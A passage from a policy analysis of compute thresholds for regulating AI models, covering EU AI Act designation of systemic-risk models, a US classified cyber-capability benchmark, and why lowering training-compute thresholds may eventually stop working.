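The panel's 60 independent experts advise on how to classify models, among other duties, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the criteria for designation, starting with a model's parameters, training data and compute. The criteria also include the model's autonomy and use of tools, which the European Commission says can be decisive. A small model that could attack a network with little human guidance might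 therefore qualify.

The Commission doesn't appear to have designated any model below the threshold by December 2026. In February, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had given lower priority to rules on the criteria for designation. The scientific panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, so it has had little time to issue alerts (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). Designations should be easy to track once they begin, because the Commission must by law publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets (European Commission, *Article 52*).

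A provider that expects to cross the threshold must notify the Commission, and can submit evidence that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the evidence, all the duties still apply to the provider, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains. Once the Commission has designated a model, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

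In the invented example, a threshold of 10^26 would need four designations and one successful rebuttal to classify every model correctly, while a threshold of 5 × 10^24 would need five rebuttals. Both need five corrections, but rebuttals are easier for the regulator. A company that wants to escape a duty will come forward with its own evidence, whereas the regulator has to find the models it should designate. This favours a low threshold with an easy rebuttal over a high one with a power to designate, as long as small companies can afford to make their case.

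Designation also covers one model at a time, while better methods lower the compute every developer needs. If the Commission designated a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, an equally capable model from another developer would still need its own decision. After several designations at similar levels of compute, the Commission would have good reason to lower the threshold instead.

### A classified test without a compute threshold

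The United States has begun to use a measure of capability directly. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires agencies to develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how high a model must score to become a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for setting that score.

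Like a limit on perplexity, such a boundary keeps up with efficiency gains, and secrecy stops developers from training for the test. But the order makes participation voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies, and can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. If a developer doesn't take part, it and the government may never learn that its model would have qualified.

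Secrecy also makes the boundary harder to check. IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, points out that the order doesn't specify which factors will decide whether a model is covered or how much of this will become public. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the boundary is too high, and a company can't plan around it before training. The test also covers only cyberattacks, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might score low.

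The results could still help calibrate a compute threshold. If agencies recorded the training compute of each model they tested, they could tell Congress the smallest amount that had produced a covered model, without revealing the questions or any company's total. But the order doesn't include a request for developers' training compute. The results would also come mostly from frontier companies unless the agencies tested cheaper open models too.

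### When lowering the threshold stops helping

Calibrating the threshold to measured capabilities will eventually make it too low to enforce. *The Closing Window* argues that a threshold on training works only if advanced models need large clusters of chips that governments can monitor, and if the models developers can train below the threshold are harmless. When models below the threshold become dangerous, a government can lower the threshold, but this works only while advanced models still need such clusters.

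Suppose someone has 16 chips, which fit into two ordinary AI servers, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and achieving 40% of that. In a year they perform

16 × 0.4 × 10^15 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

where 3.15 × 10^7 is the number of seconds in a year. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, the compute needed has to fall 500-fold before this small cluster is enough. That takes 5.7 years if it falls threefold a year and 2.7 years if it falls tenfold. The legislature could then set the threshold at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, but the regulator would have little chance of finding two servers in a private building.

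The claim assumes, among other things, that efficiency gains will continue until a dangerous model needs very little compute. The limited capacity of small models might stop the compute requirement from falling that far. *The Closing Window* proposes restricting research on better algorithms to slow the fall, but says such restrictions would probably be hard to verify, particularly if AI systems can do the research themselves.

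The argument also assumes that small clusters stay unmonitored. Most AI computing power is now in a few large data centres, which makes it fairly easy to track, and governments could extend monitoring to smaller clusters, though this would require more intrusive checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software in cooperative cloud data centres can identify AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to hide their training, and it does worse when they spread the training over several providers. If developers learn to train one model across many small sites, the first condition could fail even if dangerous models still need a lot of compute.

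The paper addresses a strict regime in which governments forbid training above a threshold and each must be able to prove to rivals that it is complying. A single hidden training run could defeat the purpose of such a regime. Laws like California's SB 53 rely on companies' own reports, and the paper acknowledges that close monitoring of training matters less for such laws. They would lose coverage gradually. A company that sells its models openly would probably still obey a threshold of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, as would the developers of hundreds of harmless models, but someone secretly training a model to commit a crime would not.

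The last assumption is that controlling training still lets governments prevent people from obtaining dangerous models. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once someone releases a dangerous model openly, other people can use it without training their own. Open models are only months behind closed ones on many tests, so such a release could happen well before two servers are enough to train a dangerous model.
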